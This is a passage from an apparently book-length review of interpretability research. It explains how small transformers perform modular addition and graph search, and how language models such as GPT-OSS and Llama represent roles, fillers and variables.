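One frequency is enough for p = 5, but with p = 113 the points crowd together. At k = 1 the right answer still scores 1, and its neighbours score cos(2π/113), or 0.998. Noise could easily erase such a small gap. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answer comes close. At k = 14 it is the answer that is off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one place short of a full turn. At k = 35 that answer scores −0.99, so adding the two frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and about 0.01 for the wrong one. The trained network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.59.

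The first and last steps are easy to locate in the network. The token vectors contain the sines and cosines of each number, and the output matrices compare the result with c. The multiplication in between is harder to locate, because most of a transformer only adds. Attention can multiply, since a head's output is a weight times a value. In two of the four heads, the weight and the value both varied as waves of the same frequency, which gives products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). These heads covered only frequencies 35 and 52. The other two heads only strengthened the original waves, so the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must have come from the feed-forward block.

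### Testing the account

Waves in the weights could be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers replaced parts of the network with what their formulas predicted. They measured the effect on the loss, the average of −ln P over the unseen pairs, where P is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is low enough to show that it got every unseen pair right. If it had got even one wrong, P for that pair would have been at most one half, adding at least 0.69 to the total. Averaged over some 8,900 pairs, that is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, more than 300 times the reported loss.

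The formula for the scores, fitted with one weight per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The remaining 5% was therefore mostly noise that made the answers slightly less certain. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 feed-forward units with simple expressions in sines and cosines of a single frequency, which raised the loss by 3% and did not change accuracy.

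Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The output matrices read ten directions in the feed-forward block, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Deleting the block's activations along those directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used different sets of three or four frequencies, and removal had the same effects in them.

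### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues repeated the removal tests at earlier points in training. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs without using those frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its performance hardly changed, but removing the frequencies did increasing damage on the training pairs, so rotation was gradually replacing memorisation. Performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

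The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure, although Power and colleagues' division network did so without it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits Varma and colleagues with a more general explanation, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. That explanation correctly predicted that a network which has generalised can fall back into memorising if training continues on too few examples.

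*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced the same delay in image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. A late jump in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a network has found an exact rule. For modular addition, the evidence for a rule comes from the weights and the removal tests.

### An exact rule over a finite table

This network gets every answer right using only continuous internal values. The argument that logic needs discrete internal states therefore fails for at least one operation, and so does Zhang's general claim that a transformer's layers cannot carry out exact symbolic operations. The answers are exact because the network picks the one with the highest score, and errors in the scores are too small to erase the right answer's lead. The network uses the same few waves to produce all 12,769 answers, rather than a separate partial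 rule for each kind of pair.

The network cannot add numbers outside its finite table, however. It has no vector for 113 or 5,000, whereas a person who has learnt to add can add numbers they have never seen. The test used new pairs of numbers that had each appeared in training, on average about 34 times in first place and 34 times in second. Marcus's copying test required more generalization, because it put a 1 in a position that had always held a 0 during training. A number left out of training altogether would have kept its random vector, with no proper place on any circle.

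Addition is also a lenient test of symbol use because the order of the numbers does not matter. The network does not have to track which number plays which role, as it would to tell "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John". Power and colleagues found that networks tended to need more training data to learn operations in which order matters than closely related ones in which it does not.

The network also went through its 3,800 examples thousands of times before it generalised. A person who knows what numbers are would need only a few examples to guess the rule, but the comparison is a little unfair because the network began with 113 meaningless symbols. Large language models learn to add from text in which numbers already have digits and a context, so this small network doesn't show how they do it.

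### A second way round the circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the rotation algorithm the Clock and reported that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, a standard one and one in which every attention head gave both numbers the same fixed weight, so attention could add their vectors but not multiply them. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles.

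The network with fixed attention used what the researchers called the Pizza algorithm, which works with the midpoint between the two numbers' points. In the example with p = 5, the points for 3 and 4 are at 216° and 288°, and their midpoint is at an angle of 252°. Doubling this angle gives 504°, a full turn plus 144°, which is again the position of 2. For some pairs, the midpoint lies in the direction opposite to the average of the two angles, but the answer is still correct because doubling the 180° error gives a full turn.

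A feed-forward block can double an angle without multiplying anything. For any angle t, the quantity |cos t| − |sin t| stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t, and the block can build an absolute value from two units, since |x| = r(x) + r(−x), where r sets negative values to zero. Trained networks used a more elaborate version of this trick. The resulting score at one frequency is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

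The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks that score when the two numbers lie far apart on the circle. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer scores 0.81 and its neighbours 0.25. For 0 + 2, which has the same answer, the scores are only 0.31 and 0.10. The method fails completely for numbers exactly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some come close, and the network compensated by combining circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 100% with all six.

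The researchers tested both formulas on single circles isolated from the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The researchers then trained many networks with attention part-way between fixed and learned. Across these networks, the dominant method changed fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as attention went from mostly fixed to mostly learned.

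Many other networks fit neither description. Only 34% of one-layer networks, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular vectors. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

### The search for a common account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one template, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers below 91 that leave 3 when divided by 7 are evenly spaced, as are those that leave 10 when divided by 13, and 10 is the only number in both sets.

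In the approximate version, each frequency gives high scores to a set of candidates, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. The exact theorem doesn't help with a modulus of 113, which is prime, but the approximate version still works. When the modulus was 66, the networks favoured frequencies that divide it, as expected from the template.

McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, if four frequencies are chosen at random for a modulus of 113, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer will outscore every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. This is consistent with the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. But the template covers both the Clock and the Pizza partly because it does not specify how a network computes its waves.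 McCracken and colleagues also could not explain why some networks learn only a few frequencies while others learn all of them.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock does not arise in practice. They re-examined the values entering the feed-forward units of a network that Zhong and colleagues had classed as a Clock. For the frequency they plotted, the values formed the same filled disc as in a Pizza network, rather than the circle of summed angles that the Clock requires. In a study of 703 trained networks, fixed and learned attention produced almost indistinguishable patterns.

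This fits the finding that attention supplied the products for only two of the five frequencies in the original network. Still, those two heads did multiply, and Zhong and colleagues had compared how the output responds to small changes in each number's vector. The two responses had a similarity of 0.99 under fixed attention and 0.33 under learned attention, so it may be too strong to say that both designs run the same algorithm. The disagreement here is only about the middle step. For the circular networks, all four groups agree that the numbers start as points on circles and that the final scores are sums of waves that peak at the right answer.

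## Finding a path through a tree

Following a chain of connections is a better test of the sequential claim than modular addition, which takes too few dependent operations to test it well. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths through trees and worked out what each of its layers contributes.

A tree in this task is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges, all leading away from a single root. Each node has at most two children, and every node except the root has exactly one parent. A node without children is a leaf. The network receives the edges in shuffled order, followed by a goal leaf and the root, and must write out the path from the root to the goal. With seven nodes, the input might be:

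E→G, A→B, C→D, A→C, E→F, C→E; goal G; root A

The correct output is C, E, G. The first step is the hardest, because the edges out of A do not show whether B or C leads to G. The network has to use the edges C→E and E→G before it writes anything. Searching upwards from G, rather than downwards from A, avoids having to choose between children at every fork, because each node has only one parent.

The trees in the experiment had 16 nodes. The network had six layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 128 numbers and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 random trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size, so the network could not have memorised them.

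### Climbing from the goal

Each edge takes up two tokens, one for its start node and one for its end node. In the first layer, the first attention head copies the start node into the position of the end node, so the position of G in "E→G" now holds both nodes. The same head copies the goal into the final position.

Probes confirmed both transfers. The researchers scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. At the end node's position, the score for reading the whole edge rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. The score for reading the goal from positions on the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00. At the start node's position, the score for the edge reached only 0.19, because that position has no access to the token after it.

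From the second layer on, the head at the final position looks for the edge that ends at the last node found and copies in the node where that edge starts. Brinkmann and colleagues call heads that do this deduction heads. In the seven-node tree, the final position builds up the route as follows:

| Layer | What the head finds | Route held at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal | G |
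| 2 | The edge E→G | G, E |
| 3 | The edge C→E | G, E, C |
| 4 | The edge A→C | G, E, C, A |

The route has now reached the root, and the node just below the root is C, so the network outputs C. On the next pass, C is the last token, and the network climbs from G again to find that E comes next. Because the first layer does the preparation, a six-layer network can climb at most five edges.

To test this account, the researchers took pairs of different trees that had the same node at a given height above the goal. They replaced the output of the head responsible for that height with its output from the other tree. If the head passes on only the identity of that node, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance, on a scale where 0% means giving every answer the same probability.

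A head that had no effect would also pass this test, so the result depends partly on the probes and attention patterns. Swapping in a different node and getting the matching wrong answer would have been more direct evidence. Brinkmann and colleagues also limited their analysis to prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although they had trained the network on shuffled lists. The prompt format made the task easier too, because a node has one token when an edge starts there and another when an edge ends there, so the network did not have to work out these roles itself.

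Even so, the mechanism is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of the sequential claim, that a pass contains no ordered steps. Layer 3 cannot look for the edge that ends at E until layer 2 has found E, and each later step up the tree likewise depends on the one before it. The weaker version, that the number of such steps is limited, fits the network well.

### When the path is too long

A path in a 16-node tree can be much longer than five edges. For these longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time during the early layers. It tracks each of these climbs at a position that holds no other useful information, such as a comma between edges. The researchers call these positions register tokens. The final position then copies any stretch of path that overlaps with its own.

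Suppose the root is nine edges above the goal, and number the nodes on the path from 0 at the goal to 9 at the root. After layer 4, the final position holds nodes 0 to 3. If one register started at node 3 and another at node 6, they now hold nodes 3 to 6 and 6 to 9. Layer 5 can attach the first of these segments and layer 6 the second, which completes the path. By climbing alone, the final position would have reached only node 5 by layer 6.

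The registers come before the goal in the text, so they have to start without information about the goal or which stretches will be needed. Each register usually started from a particular node. The one at position 36, for example, mostly started from node 6, except when node 6 was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list. Some of this work is bound to be wasted, but it takes no extra time because the model processes the positions in parallel.

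A probe could read the expected stretches from the registers with an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers also overwrote the registers after layer 4 with their contents from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, hardly any at five, and a clear effect beyond that. The network also used a heuristic, so its predictions for long paths did not depend entirely on the registers.

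The heuristic favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each of these edges raises the score of the node where it starts and lowers the score of the node where it ends. In the seven-node tree, with A as the current node, the heads skip A→B and A→C. If the other four edges count equally, C gains two points and E gains two but loses one. B stays at zero, while D, F and G each lose a point. C therefore has the highest score, although the heuristic doesn't use the goal.

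This rule would also favour C if the goal were B, although climbing easily solves that case. The rule is more useful on long paths, because a path of ten edges uses 11 of the 16 nodes and leaves five for side branches, so the wrong child is often a leaf or missing. The model therefore reaches 99.7% accuracy by combining an orderly search, some speculative work in parallel and a good guess.

### Merging reachable sets

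In a general graph, a node can have several parents, so searching backwards also involves choices. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal in graphs with one-way edges and no loops. This task is equivalent to finding proofs in a simple logic, where "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur" is an edge between two statements, and proving that Alice sheds means finding a path to that statement. When the researchers wrote the edges as such sentences, small networks learned in much the same way.

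They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In the seven-node tree, the lookahead is 1 because B is a dead end. Random graphs also tend to have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a network trained on them did badly at a lookahead of 5. The researchers therefore built a balanced training set in which all lookaheads were equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes, was almost perfect at lookaheads of up to 20.

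This network works from every node at once, including nodes irrelevant to the question, rather than climbing from a single goal. The position for each node holds a set of nodes that can be reached from it, or alternatively a set of nodes from which it can be reached. In each layer, the position copies the set held by a node at the edge of its own set and merges the two. In the seven-node tree, suppose each node's set starts with its parent, so G has E, E has C and C has A. After one merge, G has E and C. A second merge, with C's set, adds A. On a longer path, C's set would by then also include C's grandparent, so G's set could reach four levels up. The reach doubles in the same way as in Sanford and colleagues' networks.

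To find this mechanism, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time and noted which changes lowered the score of the network's answer. They then changed individual node names and positions in the input to see what information each important weight depended on. On the 2,000 inputs they examined, merging explained almost all of the trained networks' answers. They did not find merging in an untrained network with the same method.

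The networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than the training problems needed, so training did not require them to double the reach with every merge. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger. A person who understood the method would keep merging for as long as the layers allowed. The network did learn a search procedure, but only well enough for its training data.

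### Why larger graphs are harder to learn

The same team then trained eight-layer networks on graphs of different sizes, using 14 random starting points for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training problems fell almost to zero. Larger networks did not solve the problem. On graphs of 31 nodes, they reached an early plateau sooner but did not reliably need less training to get past it. If each layer doubles the distance a network can search, eight layers should be enough for graphs of this size, so the difficulty seems to be in learning the method rather than in having too few layers.

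Training data can also push a network away from search. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the related problem of deciding which nodes in a graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers and no negative weights can detect connections over distances of up to 3ᴸ and no further. When the training data include many connected nodes that are further apart than this, the correct method misses those connections. The network can still improve its score by guessing that two nodes are connected if each has many edges, which is usually true in a random graph.

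A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 nodes was almost perfect on new random graphs, but it almost never got a graph of two separate ten-node chains completely right. No two connected nodes in those chains are more than nine edges apart, so two layers should have been enough. When Ye and colleagues left graphs with longer distances out of the training set, the network also handled the chains. When it was trained only on much easier graphs, it failed at longer distances. Something similar may explain the heuristic in the tree network, whose training paths were sometimes too long for it to climb.

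Performance also depends on the shape of the graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalisation on disconnected chains. A grid can be laid out in a few dimensions, and the paper suggests that networks learn such a layout and use it to predict whether a path exists. If so, success on grids may involve little search.

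Training without easy problems is another obstacle. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from the start. The model had to name the first node on the branch that ends at the goal. Each model trained on branches of a single length and received feedback only on its answer, so it got no credit for a partly correct search.

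An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch managed three steps but not four, and adding layers did not help. Two much larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026 that the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven when they gave it worked examples and switched off its written reasoning. These figures are generous, because a model counted as reaching a length if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

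With the balanced training set, by contrast, a six-layer network with vectors only 16 numbers wide handled 20 steps. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture of easy and hard problems. A network that can already search three steps back needs only one more round of the same operation to search four, but one that sees only six-step problems has to learn all the rounds at once. In support of this, models trained only on five-step problems did better than chance on problems of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never learned them.

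The errors on these longer problems also suggest backward search. Of the wrong answers from a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B, 95% were nodes on the correct branch but not next to the start. A model would make such errors if it worked back from the goal and ran out of steps before reaching the start. Whenever the small transformer solved graphs with three or more branches, its attention likewise concentrated on the path between the goal and the start.

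### Searching in writing

A transformer that writes out its search does not have to fit all of it into one pass, but the search can still be hard to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained networks to continue a written depth-first search, which follows one branch until it finds the goal or a dead end, then goes back to the last node with an unexplored child. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried. Training still became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation to learn the task.

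This difficulty does not come from the architecture either. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that two layers can carry out a written depth-first search exactly, with an internal width that grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes. One layer would need a width that grows with the square of the number of nodes. The paper also proves that training can teach a two-layer network to do this on unseen graphs if the training examples follow a carefully designed curriculum.

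On star graphs, written search was very easy to learn. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path backwards from the goal, and after 20 training updates the models solved problems that required 20 steps. Each step requires the model to find only the parent of the last node it wrote, whereas depth-first search also requires it to check which nodes it has already visited and which node to return to. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same strategy on trees, using a single-layer transformer. The model must write the path from the goal to the root, detect that it has reached the root, and then write the path in reverse.

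Models can also learn to search by writing out the steps, and then carry out more of the search internally. Xu and colleagues first trained their small transformer on examples with written steps, then gradually removed the steps. With two branches, the model then solved six-step problems perfectly in a single pass, twice the length it could solve when trained on answers alone.

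## Symbols and their roles inside a language model

The tree-search network had separate tokens for the two roles of a node, but an English word usually looks the same whatever its role. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, and only their arrangement shows who is chasing whom. Turning an active sentence into a passive one, or deriving Q from P and "if P, then Q", also depends on arrangement.

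Suppose a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector for each word. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would then have identical representations. If the vector for cats is (1, 2) and the vector for dogs is (3, 1), the two nouns add up to (4, 3) in either order, and the verb adds the same vector to both sentences. Cognitive scientists call the task of tying each item to its position the binding problem, and they usually discuss it in relation to the brain.

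A network could avoid the problem by having a separate vector for every pairing of word and position, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. But like Fodor and Pylyshyn's "A&B" node, these vectors would have no parts, so the vector for cats-as-subject would reveal nothing about the one for cats-as-object. The network would also need a million vectors to represent 50,000 words in 20 positions.

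### Multiplying a word by its position

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. Each item, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every number in f by every number in r and arranges the results in a grid. The sum of the grids for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole structure.

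For example, let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), and leave out the verb:

| Pair or sentence | First row of grid | Second row of grid |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum for "cats chase dogs" | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| dogs ⊗ subject | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| cats ⊗ object | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Sum for "dogs chase cats" | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The two sentences now have different grids, and each filler can be recovered from them. Multiplying each row by the subject role, adding the products, and halving the sum gives the subject of the first sentence. The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for cats. The same calculation with the object role gives (3, 1), or dogs. Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a combination of the others, so adding a third role, for the verb, would require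 role vectors of at least three numbers. In practice, recovery can still be accurate when the roles overlap a little.

The general formula is

W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

The matrix W turns the grid into a vector of whatever length the network uses, and may stretch and rotate it. The vector b adds a fixed shift. The resulting numbers can look like noise to a person, but a later layer can undo the stretching and rotation with its own matrix.

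This formula is restrictive enough to test. Because it is a sum, changing the subject from cats to foxes must shift the vector by the same amount whether the foxes chase dogs or birds. The design of a neural network does not guarantee this.

### Replacing a network's vectors with the formula

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues including Smolensky, tests whether ordinary networks develop such representations through training.

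They record a network's internal vectors on many inputs and choose the fillers and roles for each input. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula matches the recorded vectors as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and let the rest of the network finish the task. The fitting doesn't consider whether the answers are right, so if they stay right, the formula has captured what the rest of the network needs. This is a more demanding test than a probe, which may use only a small part of the vector.

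The researchers began with ten small recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. When the role of a letter was its distance from both ends of the list, every network still reversed at least 99.98% of the lists. Counting only from the left worked badly, as did treating the list as an unordered bag of letters. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours also did worse, although this gave 729 roles to adjust instead of 21, so the number of adjustable values does not explain the good fit. The unordered bag worked fairly well in networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order does not matter.

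The team then studied seven large language models with public weights: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. A full stop comes after all the words of a sentence, so its vector can contain information about all of them. The researchers trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone, then gave it the formula's vector instead. With the roles of subject, verb and object, it perfectly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet".

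For more complicated sentences, the separate transformer reconstructed the text more accurately from the formula's vectors than from the model's own. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the model's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors follow the role-filler structure imperfectly and that the formula supplies a cleaner version of it. But some of what the formula removes may still be useful to the language model, since a full stop's vector also has to help predict the next sentence.

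### Six tasks on GPT-OSS

These tests show that the structure is present, but not that the language models use it, because a newly trained network extracted it. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced the answers itself. It had to evaluate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, choose the valid conclusion of a syllogism, predict the output of a short Python program, and rewrite sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. The prompts elicited the final answer directly, without a written chain of thought.

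The researchers replaced the vector at every token in the part of the prompt that changed between problems, in all 25 layers they counted. The formula worked best when each token's vector contained that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "spy" in a role that combines the subject's position with the verb's. With these roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal level on all six tasks, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

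The arithmetic result also suggests where the calculation takes place. The formula adds a separate contribution for each number, so its vectors contain the numbers but not their products. With those vectors in place, GPT-OSS must multiply the numbers afterwards, at the positions where it generates the answer.

### Changing a 3 into an 8

If the vectors are sums of role-filler pairs, an experimenter should be able to replace one pair with another. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS answers −14. The formula for the vectors includes a term for the 3 at its own position and at every later one. At each of these positions, in every layer, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the term for 3 in its role and added the term for 8 in the same role. GPT-OSS then answered −34, the value of −2 + 8 × −4.

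The edit supplied only an 8 in a certain place and contained no information about −34. The model had to combine the 8 with the −2 and −4 already there. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, the average success rate was 90.3%. In the Python task, edits could change which function the program called (95%) or which variable it used (96%).

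They could also keep a filler and change its role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". These edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives in the present-tense task and 89% of the time for whole prepositional phrases.

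When the researchers edited only the vectors at the word itself, they could still change a filler almost as well, but they could change roles much less reliably. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in one place and spread information about the arrangement over many positions.

These edits might have moved words only along the line of text, without affecting grammatical roles. To check, the researchers compared two sentences in which the same movement has different grammatical effects:

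- In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from a phrase about the subject to the object.
- In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving it to the librarian takes it from the object to a phrase about the object.

In both cases, the adjective moves from fifth place to eighth. If only position mattered, the edit designed for one sentence would also work on the other. In pairs like these, the right edit succeeded at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. The difference was smaller for sentences with relative clauses, such as "the professor who advises the ambassador", where the wrong edit succeeded in up to 61% of cases. The roles in GPT-OSS are therefore largely grammatical, but word order influences them somewhat.

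### Combinations left out of the fit

A good fit does not by itself rule out a separate vector for each word in each position, because the formula is flexible enough to reproduce such vectors too. The researchers therefore left some word-position pairs out when fitting the formula. They might include "scientist" in other positions but never as the subject. The formula can then predict the missing vector from those for "scientist" in other positions and for other words as the subject, but only if the network builds its pairs from shared parts rather than using an independent vector for each.

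To confirm this reasoning, they built an artificial network with an independent random vector for every pair. The formula reproduced the pairs used to fit it and failed completely on the others.

Chance accuracy on this test can be fairly high. If n pairs are unfamiliar, the formula could identify the n leftover words and put them into the n empty places at random, which succeeds once in n! attempts. That is 50% for two pairs and less than 1% for five. In three language models, the formula reached 86 to 90% on inputs with five unfamiliar pairs. This required a penalty during fitting for using more dimensions than necessary, and accuracy was zero without it.

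On GPT-OSS, the formula also did well on five of the six tasks. In the examples used to tune the penalty, which had two unfamiliar pairs, accuracy was 94% for syllogisms and 100% for code and the three grammar tasks. For arithmetic it was 43%, slightly worse than guessing. The arithmetic test removed three digits from each position, which left few others to learn from, but GPT-OSS may also not combine digits and positions so regularly.

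The results for the other tasks answer one part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, that a network's representations need not have parts. In these tasks, the same parts recur in different combinations. But the researchers left the pairs out only when fitting the formula. GPT-OSS had presumably met common words in every ordinary position during training, so the test does not show how it would treat a word in a position where it had never seen that word.

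Networks often do badly on that harder test. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. They suggest that a network may develop orderly vectors only for the combinations it was trained on. Older word-vector models illustrate how this could happen. In them, king − man + woman came out close to queen, but only because the training text contained the word "queen", so training could shape its vector to fit the pattern.

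### What the formula does not explain

The experimenters choose the roles, so the method can confirm a hypothesis about roles but cannot find one. A scheme with more detail than the network uses can also fit perfectly, because the fitting can make the extra distinctions irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim only that some role-filler structure is present, not that they have found the exact roles. The method also cannot distinguish between several rival proposals for combining symbols in vectors, which are special cases of the same formula.

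The formula also describes the finished vectors but not how the network makes them. A transformer has no component that computes tensor products, so attention and the feed-forward blocks must reach the same result in some other way. The tasks were also simple enough for a short program to solve perfectly. Ordinary conversation contains ambiguity and vagueness, and its roles are much harder to list in advance.

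Syllogisms show why well-organized representations are not enough for reasoning. One problem gives the premises "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", and the model should choose "No gamblers are polite agents" from four conclusions. The formula closely reproduced GPT-OSS's performance, but that performance was only 76%, the lowest of the six tasks. To solve the problem, the model must keep track of which noun stands where in each premise and also apply the right rule.

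McCoy and colleagues take an intermediate position in the dispute about symbols. They reject the view that the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary, since the networks developed something like symbols without being given them. They also doubt that networks implement a symbol system exactly, because edits to an exact system should always work and theirs worked 90.3% of the time. This second inference is weaker, since some edits could have failed because the roles were poorly chosen or the fit was imperfect. The figure therefore does not directly measure how symbolic GPT-OSS is.

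### Three stages in Llama

An account of the processing has to identify the components that assign roles and use them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such components in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They showed it two complete examples of a pattern and asked it to finish a third, as in

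lamp river lamp; stone cloud stone; grape door …

This is the pattern ABA, so the answer is "grape". In the pattern ABB it would be "door". The researchers drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, so associations between particular words could not help. Llama was right 95% of the time. Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that infants can learn abstract rules.

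The researchers identified three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third item of each example with the two before it. In "lamp river lamp", they attend from the second "lamp" to the first. The researchers hypothesize that these heads copy only the position of the match, not the word, and so produce much the same output for "stone cloud stone". That output serves as the variable A.

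In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the last item of each complete example. That item is A both times, so the heads predict that A comes next. In the later layers, retrieval heads look up the word that has the role of A in the unfinished example, "grape", and copy it to the output. Programmers call this last operation dereferencing, which means using a variable's name to fetch its current value.

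To separate variables from words, Yang and colleagues compared runs such as these, shown here with only one complete example:

- Run 1: lamp river lamp; grape door …
- Run 2: river lamp lamp; door grape …

Run 1 follows the pattern ABA and run 2 follows ABB, but both have "lamp" as the third word and "grape" as the right answer. The researchers copied internal vectors from run 2 into run 1. If the vectors carry the variable B, run 1 should now follow ABB and answer "door". Neither run would normally answer "door", so copying a word from run 2 cannot explain a shift towards that answer.

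Yang and colleagues measured how much each transfer raised the score of "door" relative to "grape". Transfers raised it at the last item of each example in the early layers and at the end of the prompt in the middle layers. In a second comparison, both runs followed the same rule and only the words in the unfinished example changed places. Here, the transfer took effect at the end of the prompt in later layers, as the hypothesis about retrieval heads predicts. They also disabled heads, and conclude that the three stages are necessary and sufficient for the task.

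This is close to what Marcus asked for, an operation on variables that applies to arbitrary new instances. It is also another case of ordered steps within one forward pass, because the later heads depend on the earlier heads' results. But the task involves only three items, two rules and one relation, sameness. The experiments do not show that Llama uses the same heads for a syllogism or an algebra problem.

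### Varied training data and a different second half

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained much smaller transformers from scratch on the same kind of pattern, with one complete example before the unfinished one. Webb had also worked on the Llama study.

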